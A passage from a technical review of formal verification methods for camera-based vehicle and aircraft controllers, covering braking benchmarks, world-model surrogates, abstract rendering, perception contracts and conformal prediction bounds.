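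Cai and colleagues could also verify more cells by making the controller slower. When it acted ten times a second instead of 20, the car moved further between roundings and only 7.4 per cent of the cells stayed unresolved. At five times a second, 3.5 per cent did. But the slower controllers were also slightly less safe. Simulations found collisions from 1.7 per cent more cells at ten times a second than at 20, and from 4.4 per cent more at five.

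*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) next settled 1,116 of the 3,868 unresolved cells. For 1,105 of those, it needed only the argument that the car would stop in time with the brakes off. Those 1,105 cells and the 2,669 verified earlier total 3,774, almost exactly the number that mechanics alone can settle. The three-step proof therefore appears to have verified only cells where the network's output makes no difference.

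### Resolving the whole grid

In their work on world models, Akinwande and colleagues later resolved every cell of the greyscale version, using the same generator in place of the camera. Their procedure starts with methods that need little compute and passes any cells these can't resolve to methods that need more.

Falsification comes first because one collision is enough to rule out a cell. The procedure simulates thousands of random starting states and latent values per cell, and recomputes any collision at higher precision to check that it is not a rounding error. A falsified cell may still contain safe states, but the whole cell counts as unsafe.

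Forward analysis follows a surviving cell through time. It bounds the images the surrogate can produce from the cell, then the distances the perception head can output for those images, then the braking commands, and finally the next states. It repeats this for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. If the upper bound on the speed falls to zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive, the cell is verified. Because the procedure doesn't round each set of states up to grid cells, it avoids the error that made the one-step method fail.

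The bounds still widen from step to step. To tighten them, the procedure adjusts the slopes of the straight lines that enclose each nonlinear operation, and splits cells that remain undecided into as many as 36 smaller ones (144 in three difficult cases). Symbolic analysis then treats several steps as one function, much like unrolling, to preserve each state's dependence on the previous one.

Backward analysis starts from the collision and works out which states can still lead to it. For instance, a car that has slowed to 2 m/s rolls less than 0.9 metres further even with the brakes off, so it can only hit an obstacle closer than that. Once the forward bounds show that the car is moving at no more than 2 m/s and is at least a metre from the obstacle, the proof is complete, and the forward analysis doesn't have to continue until the car stops. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues had developed this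 combination of forward and backward steps in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for systems whose controllers receive the true state.

The table gives the number of cells that each stage settled, for the greyscale version and for a colour version that used a different surrogate:

| Stage | Outcome | Greyscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
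| Forward analysis | Verified | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and splitting | Verified | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | Verified | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | Verified | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| None | Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | | 1,043 | 550 |

In the greyscale version, backward analysis again verified 3,774 cells, so it probably covered only the cells that are safe without any braking. The other stages verified another 2,762. These are the main advance, because the car is safe in them only if the network brakes, and the proof shows that it brakes enough for every image in the surrogate's range. All but about 150 of the 3,464 falsified cells contain a state from which no controller could prevent a collision, so the networks fail in only about one in 20 of the cells where their output matters.

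Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet worked out why. They calculated the bounds in single-precision arithmetic and don't claim that the proofs are sound against rounding errors in the software.

Computing time varied widely across the grid. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified took less than 10 GPU-hours. Four fifths of the grid took 160 GPU-hours, and the last fifth took 880. Computing time also grows steeply with the number of state variables. If the obstacle could move, its speed would be a third variable, and the grid would have a million cells at the same resolution. At the same average time per cell, checking them would take over 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 years on one GPU.

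The greyscale proof also covers little visual variety, although it took a thousand GPU-hours. The generator has four latent variables, which account for everything in the image except the distance. Cai and colleagues trained it on values drawn from a standard normal distribution, where values around 1 or −1 are common, but both teams' proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. In a random draw, all four values fall in that range about four times in a billion. The greyscale proof therefore covers little more than a single image for each distance.

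### A surrogate with the sun as its input

Akinwande and colleagues designed their own surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model, so that the range of conditions is easy to interpret. It generates an image from the state and a few latent variables, each a physical quantity. The colour version of the braking benchmark has only one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. A proof over this whole range covers every sun height that the model can render.

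The model starts from a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features computed from the state and doubles its resolution three times. The sun's height enters only near the end, where it brightens, darkens or shifts whole layers of the image. The state therefore determines the obstacle's position and size, while the sun's height determines the lighting. This design also keeps the proof manageable, since standard verifiers already handle nearly every operation in the model.

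For training, the researchers recorded 240 drives in one CARLA town, with a new sun height for each drive. Unlike the training data, the proof lets the sun jump to any height between one image and the next. This makes some cells harder to verify, but the result also covers glare that lasts for the whole stop. The Markov chains used for taxiing couldn't represent lasting glare because they drew each error independently.

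The colour world model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the colour generator that Cai and colleagues released. Akinwande and colleagues tested both on 2,487 simulator frames from drives held out of the world model's training. The typical pixel error was 12 per cent of the brightness range for the world model and 19 per cent for the generator. On a structural similarity score, where 1 means identical, the world model scored 0.82 and the generator 0.49. The comparison may favour the world model because it was trained on drives in the same town, whereas the generator's training images are unpublished. The difference in size still matters, because the verification problem for the generator didn't fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 GPU.

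With the world model as a surrogate, the procedure resolved 82 per cent of the colour grid in 550 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the 1,825 unresolved cells had yet to be analysed, and the researchers estimate that the full grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

That percentage is less impressive when the cells that are safe without braking are excluded. If the verified cells include all of these, only about 900 verified cells depend on the network, and more than 60 per cent of the cells where perception matters are still unresolved. The greyscale run shows that the procedure can resolve such cells, but the images in that run barely varied, and nobody yet knows how many cells it can resolve when the sun can be anywhere in the sky.

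### The price of attention

The colour result comes with another qualification. The released colour benchmark has a perception head that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional head, which is easier to verify. To measure the difference, they trained three heads on the same simulator frames and gave each about 10 GPU-hours, starting from the same block of 100 cells:

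| Perception head | Parameters | Cells verified | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, same size as the released head | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The two small heads are equally accurate and about the same size, so attention seems to account for a factor of about two in proof time. Most of the remaining difference comes from size. The timings are rough because up to three processes shared a GPU. A developer would have to choose between the last head, which estimates distances more than twice as accurately, and the first, which allows twelve times as many proofs in the same time.

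Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. The network computes a "query" and a "key" for each part of the image, and multiplies the query of one part by the key of another to score how relevant they are to each other. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a query and a key both equal an unknown number x between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative. A verifier that bounds the query and key separately ignores the fact that they are equal, so it has to allow for a product of −1. In a real network, this imprecision adds up over many pairs.

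In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the query and the keys can all vary within boxes. If the query is fixed, the worst case can be computed efficiently, even with the softmax in place. This is evidence against the common view, stated in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), that softmax is what makes transformers hard to verify. Ataei also developed a method that gives tighter bounds. In tests on the language model GPT-2, bounds from linear bound propagation, the technique behind the leading verifiers, were typically four to 20 times looser. Tighter bounds might make it practical to verify the accurate head, but Ataei's method handles one attention unit at a time, and nobody has yet used it in a control loop.

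### From the surrogate to the camera

As with taxiing, these theorems carry over to a real car only if, for every real image taken in a given state, the surrogate can produce one that leads to the same braking command, or to one within the margin the proof allows. Akinwande and colleagues instead measure average similarity, which is a much weaker property. Suppose a distant car fills four of the 1,024 pixels in a greyscale image. A surrogate that left out the car but got everything else exactly right would show the controller an empty road, yet its typical pixel error would be at most 6 per cent, half that of the colour world model.

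One remedy is to train the surrogate on how the controller responds to its images. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, penalised their model for differences between the real and generated images, both in their pixels and in the commands the controller gives for them. Their model also has no latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning mainly add variety and make the computed sets needlessly wide.

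Proofs are easier with a deterministic model. In a revised version of their paper, which includes their own braking task with four state variables, Geng and colleagues computed sets between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN. But a deterministic model produces only one image of an obstacle 20 metres away, so it can't represent that obstacle at both noon and dusk, and a proof based on it doesn't cover changes in lighting. For a car that drives outdoors, proofs based on the stochastic model are more relevant, even though they leave more cells unresolved.

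The first version of the paper also tried to bound the difference between the original system and the surrogate statistically, using conformal prediction. The researchers ran both systems from the same random starting states and recorded the largest distance between them in each run. With 99 runs, for example, they would take the 95th smallest of these distances. In a new run from a randomly drawn starting state, the two systems then stay within that distance of each other with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Enlarging the surrogate's reachable set by that distance gives a set that contains the original system's state with the same probability.

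This step needs no theorem about images, but it can leave many successful starting cells unconfirmed. Geng and colleagues tested it on three standard control problems. The share of these cells that they could confirm fell only from 96 to 94 per cent for a car climbing a hill, but from 85 to 13 per cent for a pole balanced on a cart, where small errors grow quickly.

The guarantee is also much weaker than the one it replaces. It applies to a randomly chosen start, not to every start, and it holds only if future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A failure rate of up to one in 20 would be unacceptable for brakes, and stricter limits require more runs, at least 999 for one failure in 1,000 and about a million for one in a million. As in the taxiing work, the "real" images came from a simulator. The revised paper drops the statistical step, limits its certificates to the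 surrogate and leaves extending them to the real system for future work.

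## Landing on a runway by camera

A runway is easier to describe mathematically than a road because it is flat, its dimensions and markings follow published standards, and nothing on it should be moving. Some researchers have therefore replaced the trained image generators used in the taxiing and braking proofs with geometric camera models. Others do not model the camera and instead rely on perception contracts, which limit the error allowed in the position estimate.

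### A camera rewritten as a network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models an aircraft whose camera images show only the two long edges of the runway, which are 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The images come from an ideal pinhole camera and are 16 by 16 pixels. A pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

In a pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance fX/Z from the middle of the image, where f is the focal length. The division complicates a proof because a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, and fX/Z is a curve in Z.

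Santa Cruz and Shoukry get round this by writing the state differently. Instead of using altitude, distance and pitch, they describe the aircraft by where the near and far ends of a runway edge appear in the image. Each position of the aircraft corresponds to exactly one set of these image coordinates, so the change loses no information, and it takes the division out of the network's part of the calculation. (They add one product of the coordinates as a fifth number, since a ReLU network cannot multiply its inputs either.)

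The network then only has to compute, for each pixel, whether the line between the two ends crosses one of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the network can test for a crossing by comparing signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the small network used earlier to explain bound propagation. The test takes 68 ReLU nodes per pixel for each edge, or about 35,000 for both edges. All the weights follow from the geometry, so this network needs no training.

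Joining it to the controller gives a single network from state to command, as the image generator did for taxiing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the image coordinates into 4,096 regions. For each region, they compute where the aircraft goes next from the centre and add a margin for the other states in the region. The margin depends on how much the command varies within the region, which is hard to compute. They therefore raise the permitted variation until the safety property fails, then use a network verifier to check whether the real variation stays below that limit. The verifier found the controller safe and took 76 seconds per region on average, a speed at which the full grid would take about 86 hours. They report running times for 100 random regions and for regions 1 to 500.

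The property is weak. It requires the aircraft to avoid one unsafe combination of position and pitch, at an altitude of 200 metres, but doesn't require it to touch down on the runway. The check looks 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds, or 50 metres of flight at the modelled speed of 25 metres per second. The resulting limit lets the commanded pitch rate vary by 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second within a region, so the property constrains the controller very little. The modelled aircraft can't turn or roll, and the image contains no noise, horizon or grass.

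Still, this proof needs no recall score, because it assumes an ideal pinhole camera looking at two lines instead of using a trained generator. We can list the ways a real camera differs from that ideal, but not the images a trained generator fails to produce.

### Bounding every image from a range of positions

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian splat scenes, which are much more realistic than two lines on an empty background. A Gaussian splat scene is a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs, often hundreds of thousands of them, fitted to photographs or simulator images of a place. Ordinary rendering computes one image from one camera position. Abstract rendering takes a continuous range of positions and computes a lower and an upper bound on the colour of each pixel. These bounds hold for every image the renderer can produce from that range.

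The renderer moves the blobs into the camera's frame of reference, projects them onto the image, computes each one's opacity at each pixel, and blends their colours from front to back. Linear bound propagation can handle most of this but gives poor results for two operations.

One difficulty is that the opacity calculation requires inverting the matrix that describes a blob's shape. For a long, thin blob, this is close to dividing by zero. In one example, a matrix entry between 0.3158 and 0.3196 leads to an entry between 37.9 and 51.9 in the inverse. Li and colleagues replaced the inverse with a series of multiplications and additions around the middle of the range, plus a bound on what the series leaves out. They also retrained one scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which made the bounds much tighter.

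The other is sorting the blobs by distance. If two blobs can swap places as the camera moves, either might come first in the list. A method that bounds each place in the list separately can then count the same blob twice, and in extreme cases the upper bound turns white. Li and colleagues do without the list and compare the blobs in pairs. If blob i has colour cᵢ and opacity aᵢ, the pixel's colour is

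Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ·[blob j is in front of blob i]),

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For fixed inputs this gives the same colour as sorting. In a test scene with three blobs, it lowered the upper bound on one pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value that random sampling found was 0.574.

Results were worse for larger scenes, such as a simulated airport with 878,000 blobs. For a camera that could shift by half a unit in any direction, bounding one image of 160 by 160 pixels took 20 minutes. The average gap between the bounds was 0.64, on a scale where the distance from black to white is 1.73, although random sampling found an average spread of only 0.07. When the camera could only rotate about one axis, by a thousandth of a radian, the gap was 0.40, compared with 0.02 from sampling. With bounds this loose, a verifier may be unable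 to tell white markings from grey tarmac.

Splitting the range into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes time. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the running time from 48 to 82 minutes. At 20 minutes per range, rendering a grid of 10,000 cells like the one in the braking benchmark would take 139 days, not including network analysis. Bounding each pixel separately also allows impossible images, such as one with the top half of the runway seen from the left of the range and the bottom half from the right.

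Li and colleagues have not yet connected the method to a controller. Their theorem is about the renderer, so it holds for a real airport only to the extent that the blobs reproduce that airport. They can vary the blobs as well as the camera, and have computed bounds for trees that shift by up to a metre or change colour. A proof might therefore be able to cover parked vehicles or fading paint. Changes in sunlight would be harder, because they alter nearly every blob at once.

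### An estimator with a certified error

Geometry can also help build the perception component itself. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, train a network to estimate a camera's pose (its position and orientation) from a black-and-white image of a flat object whose shape is known exactly. They test it on a slow-vehicle road sign and the markings at the end of a runway, which they describe with 2 and 19 polygons respectively. A geometric model that can draw the object from any pose supplies both the training images and a regular grid of test poses covering the whole region where the estimator is meant to work.

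They extend the test results to poses between the grid points as follows. Let η be the grid spacing, ε the largest error at any grid point, L₁ the most that the image can change per unit of camera movement, and L₂ the most that the estimate can change per unit of change in the image. For any pose in the region, there is a grid pose at most η away. The estimates for the two poses differ by at most L₁L₂η, the estimate at the grid pose is off by at most ε, and the poses themselves are η apart. In total,

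error ≤ η(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Another term allows for different poses that produce the same image. No such pair appeared on the grids tested, so the term was set to zero, but a finite grid cannot rule out such pairs elsewhere.

For the road sign, the spacing was 50 mm, L₁ was 1, L₂ was 0.165 and the largest grid error was 375 mm, which gives a bound of 434 mm. The bound on the angle is 21.8 degrees. For the runway markings, the bounds are 2.03 metres and 31.5 degrees.

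The certified bound for the runway markings guarantees less than a fixed guess would. The markings were a model measuring 30 by 10 centimetres, and the camera was between 1.2 and 4 metres away. Always reporting the centre of the test region, without using the image, would give errors of at most 1.64 metres and 20 degrees, if errors are straight-line distances. For the road sign, a fixed guess could be off by 0.82 metres and 45 degrees, so that bound does give some information about the network. Median errors on the runway markings were far smaller than the bound, at 128 mm and 2.5 degrees. The runway bound is loose mainly because the network does badly at a few poses, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover those.

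The proof also has a gap, because Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1 without deriving it, and no finite value is correct for black-and-white images. A pixel flips from 0 to 1 at an exact camera position, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel. Counting how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid points might repair the proof, but it would change the printed bounds.

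Conventional geometric methods, which match points in the image to points on the object, remain competitive. On the runway markings, one of them had a median position error of 23 mm, less than a fifth of the network's, but it found no acceptable estimate for about one image in ten, whereas the network always gives one. Santa Cruz and colleagues also ran their system on 1,320 frames from a real camera, in a cluttered room and over a much smaller range of poses, but they did not use the estimates to control anything.

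### Perception contracts

None of these methods has yet produced a proof that an aircraft lands safely using realistic images. Perception contracts make such a proof possible, on the assumption that perception keeps within the contract. A group at the University of Illinois first used contracts for lane keeping, a system with three state variables. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, extended them to aircraft. (Yangge Li is the first author of this paper and of the one on abstract rendering.)

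A contract M assigns to each true state s a set M(s) of acceptable estimates. The two tasks that Mitra and colleagues distinguish, conformance and correctness, then become exact conditions:

- Conformance: for every state s in a stated region and all conditions e in a stated set, the actual estimate h(g(s, e)) lies in M(s).
- Correctness: if perception could return any estimate in M(s) at every step, the closed loop would still meet its safety requirement.

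If both conditions hold, and the region contains every state the system can reach, then the real system is safe, because the proof covers every estimate it will receive. The reachable states depend on perception, but the argument isn't circular because a very rough over-approximation of them is enough to start with. The contract then yields a much tighter one.

Existing reachability tools can check correctness, but network verifiers can't check conformance because the formula for g is missing and the perception component often isn't a single network. Li and colleagues study a landing system in which a network finds key points of the runway in the image and a conventional algorithm computes the aircraft's pose from them. They treat the whole pipeline as a black box and measure conformance on samples.

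A one-dimensional example shows how the proof of correctness works. Let s be the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line. At each step the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated distance, so

s′ = s − kŝ, with k between 0 and 1.

The contract says that the estimate is off by at most a + b|s|, where b is less than 1, so perception may be less accurate further from the line. Writing ŝ = s + w, where w is the error, gives s′ = (1 − k)s − kw, and therefore

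|s′| ≤ (1 − k)|s| + k(a + b|s|).

If |s| is at most R, the right-hand side is at most

R − k((1 − b)R − a).

This is no greater than R as long as (1 − b)R ≥ a. The set of states with |s| ≤ R is therefore invariant whenever

R ≥ a/(1 − b).

With a = 0.2 metres and b = 0.1, R is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22 metres. An aircraft that starts within 22 centimetres of the line stays within that distance under any sequence of errors the contract permits. R does not depend on k, because at 22 centimetres the permitted error is also 22 centimetres, so perception may report that the aircraft is on the line, and the controller then does nothing.

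An aircraft that starts outside this set moves towards it. With k = 0.5, each step cuts the part of its offset above 22 centimetres by at least 45 per cent, so an aircraft that starts 5 metres from the line is within 24 centimetres of it after ten steps. If b were 1 or more, the error could always cancel the offset, and steering could not guarantee a return to the line.

Developers can also work backwards from the formula to set a requirement on perception. If the aircraft has to stay within half a metre of the line and b is 0.1, then a can be at most 0.45 metres. They can test this requirement on any image with a known position, but the proof holds only if every estimate meets it. With k = 0.5, a single error of 3 metres can move an aircraft from 22 centimetres off the line to 1.6 metres off in one step.

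### Finding the light in which a landing is safe

The landing study simulates an aircraft that starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and 120 metres above the ground, flying at 10 metres per second down a 3-degree slope. Six numbers describe its state: three for position, two for the direction of the nose and one for speed. The perception software comes from a real prototype. The aircraft must either pass through a sequence of boxes that get smaller towards the runway or abandon the approach.

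Li and colleagues varied two conditions, the strength of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on a scale where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun to the runway, from −6 to 34 degrees. They knew that at least one landing succeeds in normal light with the sun at zero degrees. Their algorithm searches outwards from the requirement and the data together:

1. Sample many states and light conditions, run the perception software on the resulting images, and fit a contract. An ordinary regression predicts the typical estimate for each state, which captures any systematic bias. A second regression finds a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
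2. Compute the reachable set of the aircraft under this contract.
3. If the set stays inside the boxes throughout, stop and report the remaining light conditions as safe.
4. If the set lies completely outside the boxes at some moment, stop and report a counterexample.
5. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into smaller groups, discard the light conditions in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, and begin again.

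Discarding the worst conditions tightens the contract, which in turn tightens the reachable set. Li and colleagues proved that the search always ends if the real system is not exactly on the borderline between safe and unsafe, every estimate conforms, and the contract approaches the software's actual behaviour as the range of conditions shrinks.

For starting positions within 5 metres of the centre line and 2 metres of the planned height, the algorithm found a safe set of conditions after 12 rounds. Much of what it excluded was predictable, since perception was mostly unreliable when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also excluded nearly normal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun was at 14 to 23 degrees. Glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. At the same sun angles, landings were safe with ambient light of 0.4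 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the dimness.

The map defines an operational design domain derived from a safety requirement, whereas designers normally specify one in advance. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would have either allowed the glare or excluded many safe conditions. The map is also practical, since an airport can calculate the sun's position from the date and time and measure the brightness.

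When Li and colleagues allowed starting heights from 100 to 140 metres, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead. They simulated 30 landings from the states and conditions it identified, and all 30 failed.

Their other study is about a drone that flies through a sequence of gates in a laboratory. Its state has 12 variables, and its perception software estimates position by comparing camera images with a learned model of the room. This system was much more sensitive, and the proof covers only starting positions in a cube 2 centimetres wide and conditions close to clear air and full light.

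| | Aircraft landing | Drone through gates |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Estimates within the contract, sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract, simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Successful flights in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Failed flights in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

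The last two rows suggest that the algorithm draws the boundary in roughly the right place, on the cautious side. The conformance figures are the weak point. The safety theorem assumes that every estimate stays within the contract, but Li and colleagues required only 90 per cent to do so in the landing study and 70 per cent for the drone. In the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of roughly 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract. That is about 14 violations per landing, so the theorem did not strictly apply to a typical flight.

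The landings succeeded anyway, presumably because the violations were small or brief enough for the controller to recover, but one landing left the computed reachable set. The evidence that the real software lands safely therefore comes from the simulations, and 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. A contract that covered every sample would have larger sets M(s), so the algorithm would have had to reject more light conditions, and might have found none that were safe.

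The percentages also depend on how the researchers drew their samples. With 40,000 samples and a contract fixed beforehand, a standard inequality puts the true rate within one percentage point of the measured rate with 99.9 per cent confidence, but only if future states and lighting follow the same distribution as the samples. Li and colleagues name distribution shift as a limitation. The distribution matters even within one simulator, where the drone's figure rose by 21 points when they measured it along actual flights (see table).

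### Using a contract in flight

A contract can't be used as a safety monitor that raises an alarm when an estimate falls outside M(s), because M takes the true state as its input. The true state is unknown in flight, which is why the system needs the camera.

The aircraft can use the contract in reverse to compute the set of true states compatible with the estimate it has just received, called the preimage of the estimate. In the one-dimensional example, if the estimate is 1 metre, the true distance s must satisfy |1 − s| ≤ 0.2 + 0.1|s|, so the preimage runs from 0.73 to 1.33 metres. If every state in the preimage is safe, the controller can continue as normal. If some are dangerous, it can act as though the worst of them were true.

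Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn such sets from data. Their inverse contract is a network that takes an estimate and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalizes the network when the ellipsoid misses the true value. It also penalizes the ellipsoid's size, because an ellipsoid that filled the whole room would always contain the true value but would be useless.

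The method was tested on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Most of the error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. The ellipsoid meant to contain the pad's true position missed it in fewer than 0.2 per cent of test cases. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed safely, and a baseline that relied on the raw estimates did not. The room, pad and camera stayed the same throughout, so the miss rate was measured only in familiar conditions.

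In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use preimages to override bad estimates while the vehicle is moving. They tested this on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. For each estimate, their method collects the states that could have produced it, picks the riskiest, and gives the controller the reading that perfect perception would report in that state. For example, if the car ahead could be 15 to 25 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 15 metres away.

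They proved that this keeps the vehicle safe, assuming that the controller is safe with perfect perception, the preimage contains the true state, and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in less risky states. The last assumption suits braking better than steering, because braking for a car that is further away than expected rarely does harm. When steering in the one-dimensional example, an estimate of zero means the vehicle could be 22 centimetres to the left or to the right, and these two states are equally risky but need opposite corrections.

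The tests in CARLA covered 54 scenarios, combining three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in every scenario. With two widely used networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for detecting lanes, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the original nine safe. The corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

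Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that in each one the true state had at some point been outside the computed set. They had obtained the sets from a network trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to output a range of answers, rather than from a proven contract. The network's range contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of test cases, whereas the theorem, as in the landing study, assumes 100 per cent.

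The correction's success also depended on the controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with the simplest steering method, but only 6 of 15 with a modified version of the Pure Pursuit algorithm, on the same roads and in the same weather. A controller determines which states the car gets into, and therefore which perception errors it encounters, so conformance figures measured with one controller may not hold for another.

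Both of these methods treat each estimate on its own, whereas the taxiing monitor of Păsăreanu and colleagues tracked the aircraft from its commands alone. The two kinds of information could be combined. If the estimate puts an aircraft between 0.73 and 1.33 metres from the centre line, and its last known position and commands put it between 0.5 and 1 metre, then it must be between 0.73 and 1 metre. If the ranges do not overlap, either the contract or the model of motion is wrong, and the aircraft can abandon the landing. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest combining their certified pose sets with predictions of motion in this way, but leave the analysis to future work.

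## Error bounds estimated from data in simulated vehicles

The safety proof in the landing study required every estimate to stay within its perception contract, but in a typical simulated landing some did not. Conformal prediction, the statistical method from the work on deterministic world models, gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to establish. It computes a bound on the errors in a future run that holds with a chosen probability, without requiring a model of the camera, the network or the weather.

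### Sorting the errors from 99 runs

Suppose a developer runs a simulated car 99 times and notes the largest perception error in each of these calibration runs. The developer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the bound. In the next run, the largest error will be within this bound with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

If 99 calibration runs and a new run all arise in the same way, the 90th smallest calibration error has a 90 per cent chance of bounding the new run's error. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it can't be larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. With K calibration runs and a permitted failure rate of δ, the bound is the error in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the calibration errors are ranked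 from smallest to largest. If that place is greater than K, the data can't support a finite bound. A 90 per cent guarantee therefore needs at least nine runs, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 runs would not change the probability of any result. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. If the developer makes 99 runs in July and the 100th in December, the new error may be much more likely to land near the end of the list, and the 90 per cent figure no longer applies. Successive images from one run aren't exchangeable either, because a single shadow can affect dozens of them, so the example uses one number per run.

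*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, explains that the probability is taken over the random draw of both the calibration runs and the new run. If many developers each made 99 runs, computed a bound and then made one more run, on average at least 90 per cent of those last runs would stay within their bounds. But a developer uses one bound for all later runs, and the 99 runs behind it may have been unusually easy. The survey gives a formula for how the share of future runs within the bound varies from one set of calibration runs to another. With 99 runs, this share has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 6 per cent of developers would get a bound that covers less than 85 per cent of future runs. A developer can instead use the 95th smallest error as the bound, which covers at least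 90 per cent of future runs with 97.5 per cent confidence.

### From a single step to a whole run

A vehicle has to be safe for a whole trip, so a bound that holds at any one step with 95 per cent probability is not much use. The simplest way to extend it is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one step fails to the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. Keeping the failure rate of a 90-step run to 5 per cent this way means allowing each step a failure probability of only 1 in 1,800, and a finite bound then needs at least 1,799 calibration runs. A half-hour drive at ten steps per second would need about 360,000 calibration runs.

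Using the largest error in each run avoids this problem, since 19 runs are enough for a 95 per cent guarantee however long the runs are. But that error then becomes the bound for the entire run. If a car can locate itself to within 2 centimetres on a straight but only to within 20 in a corner, the safety proof has to allow for 20 centimetres everywhere. This enlarges the reachable set from the first step, and the set may touch a wall that the car would never hit.

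*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and uses a different error bound in each. For each calibration run, the method records the largest error in each region. It also divides the permitted failure rate among the regions. If three regions are allowed rates of 1, 1 and 3 per cent, the union bound limits the failure rate for the whole run to 5 per cent, regardless of the number of steps.

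A search program chooses the boundaries and the division of the failure rate, with more weight on states that the vehicle visits often or early in a run. It uses separate runs for this, because bounds computed from the same runs that shaped the regions would tend to be too small. A reachability tool called Verisig then follows the vehicle's motion, allowing any error up to the bound for the current region. If xₖ is the true state at step k, Xₖ the computed set for that step and α the permitted failure rate, the guarantee is

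P(xₖ is in Xₖ at every step k) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is over random starting states and perception errors, and α was 0.05. The state can leave the computed sets only if some error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most 5 per cent of runs. Therefore, if none of the sets touches a wall, at least 95 per cent of runs are free of collisions.

Geng and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems, with 4,000 runs of each. The first is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner in a hallway. Its perception combines a network that processes a 21-beam LiDAR scan with a particle filter, which tracks thousands of guesses about where the car is.

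They compared their method with an earlier one whose bounds vary with time instead of state. The table shows the version of each method that gave the smallest reachable sets:

| | Mountain car, by region | Mountain car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
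| Verified distance from the walls | – | – | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

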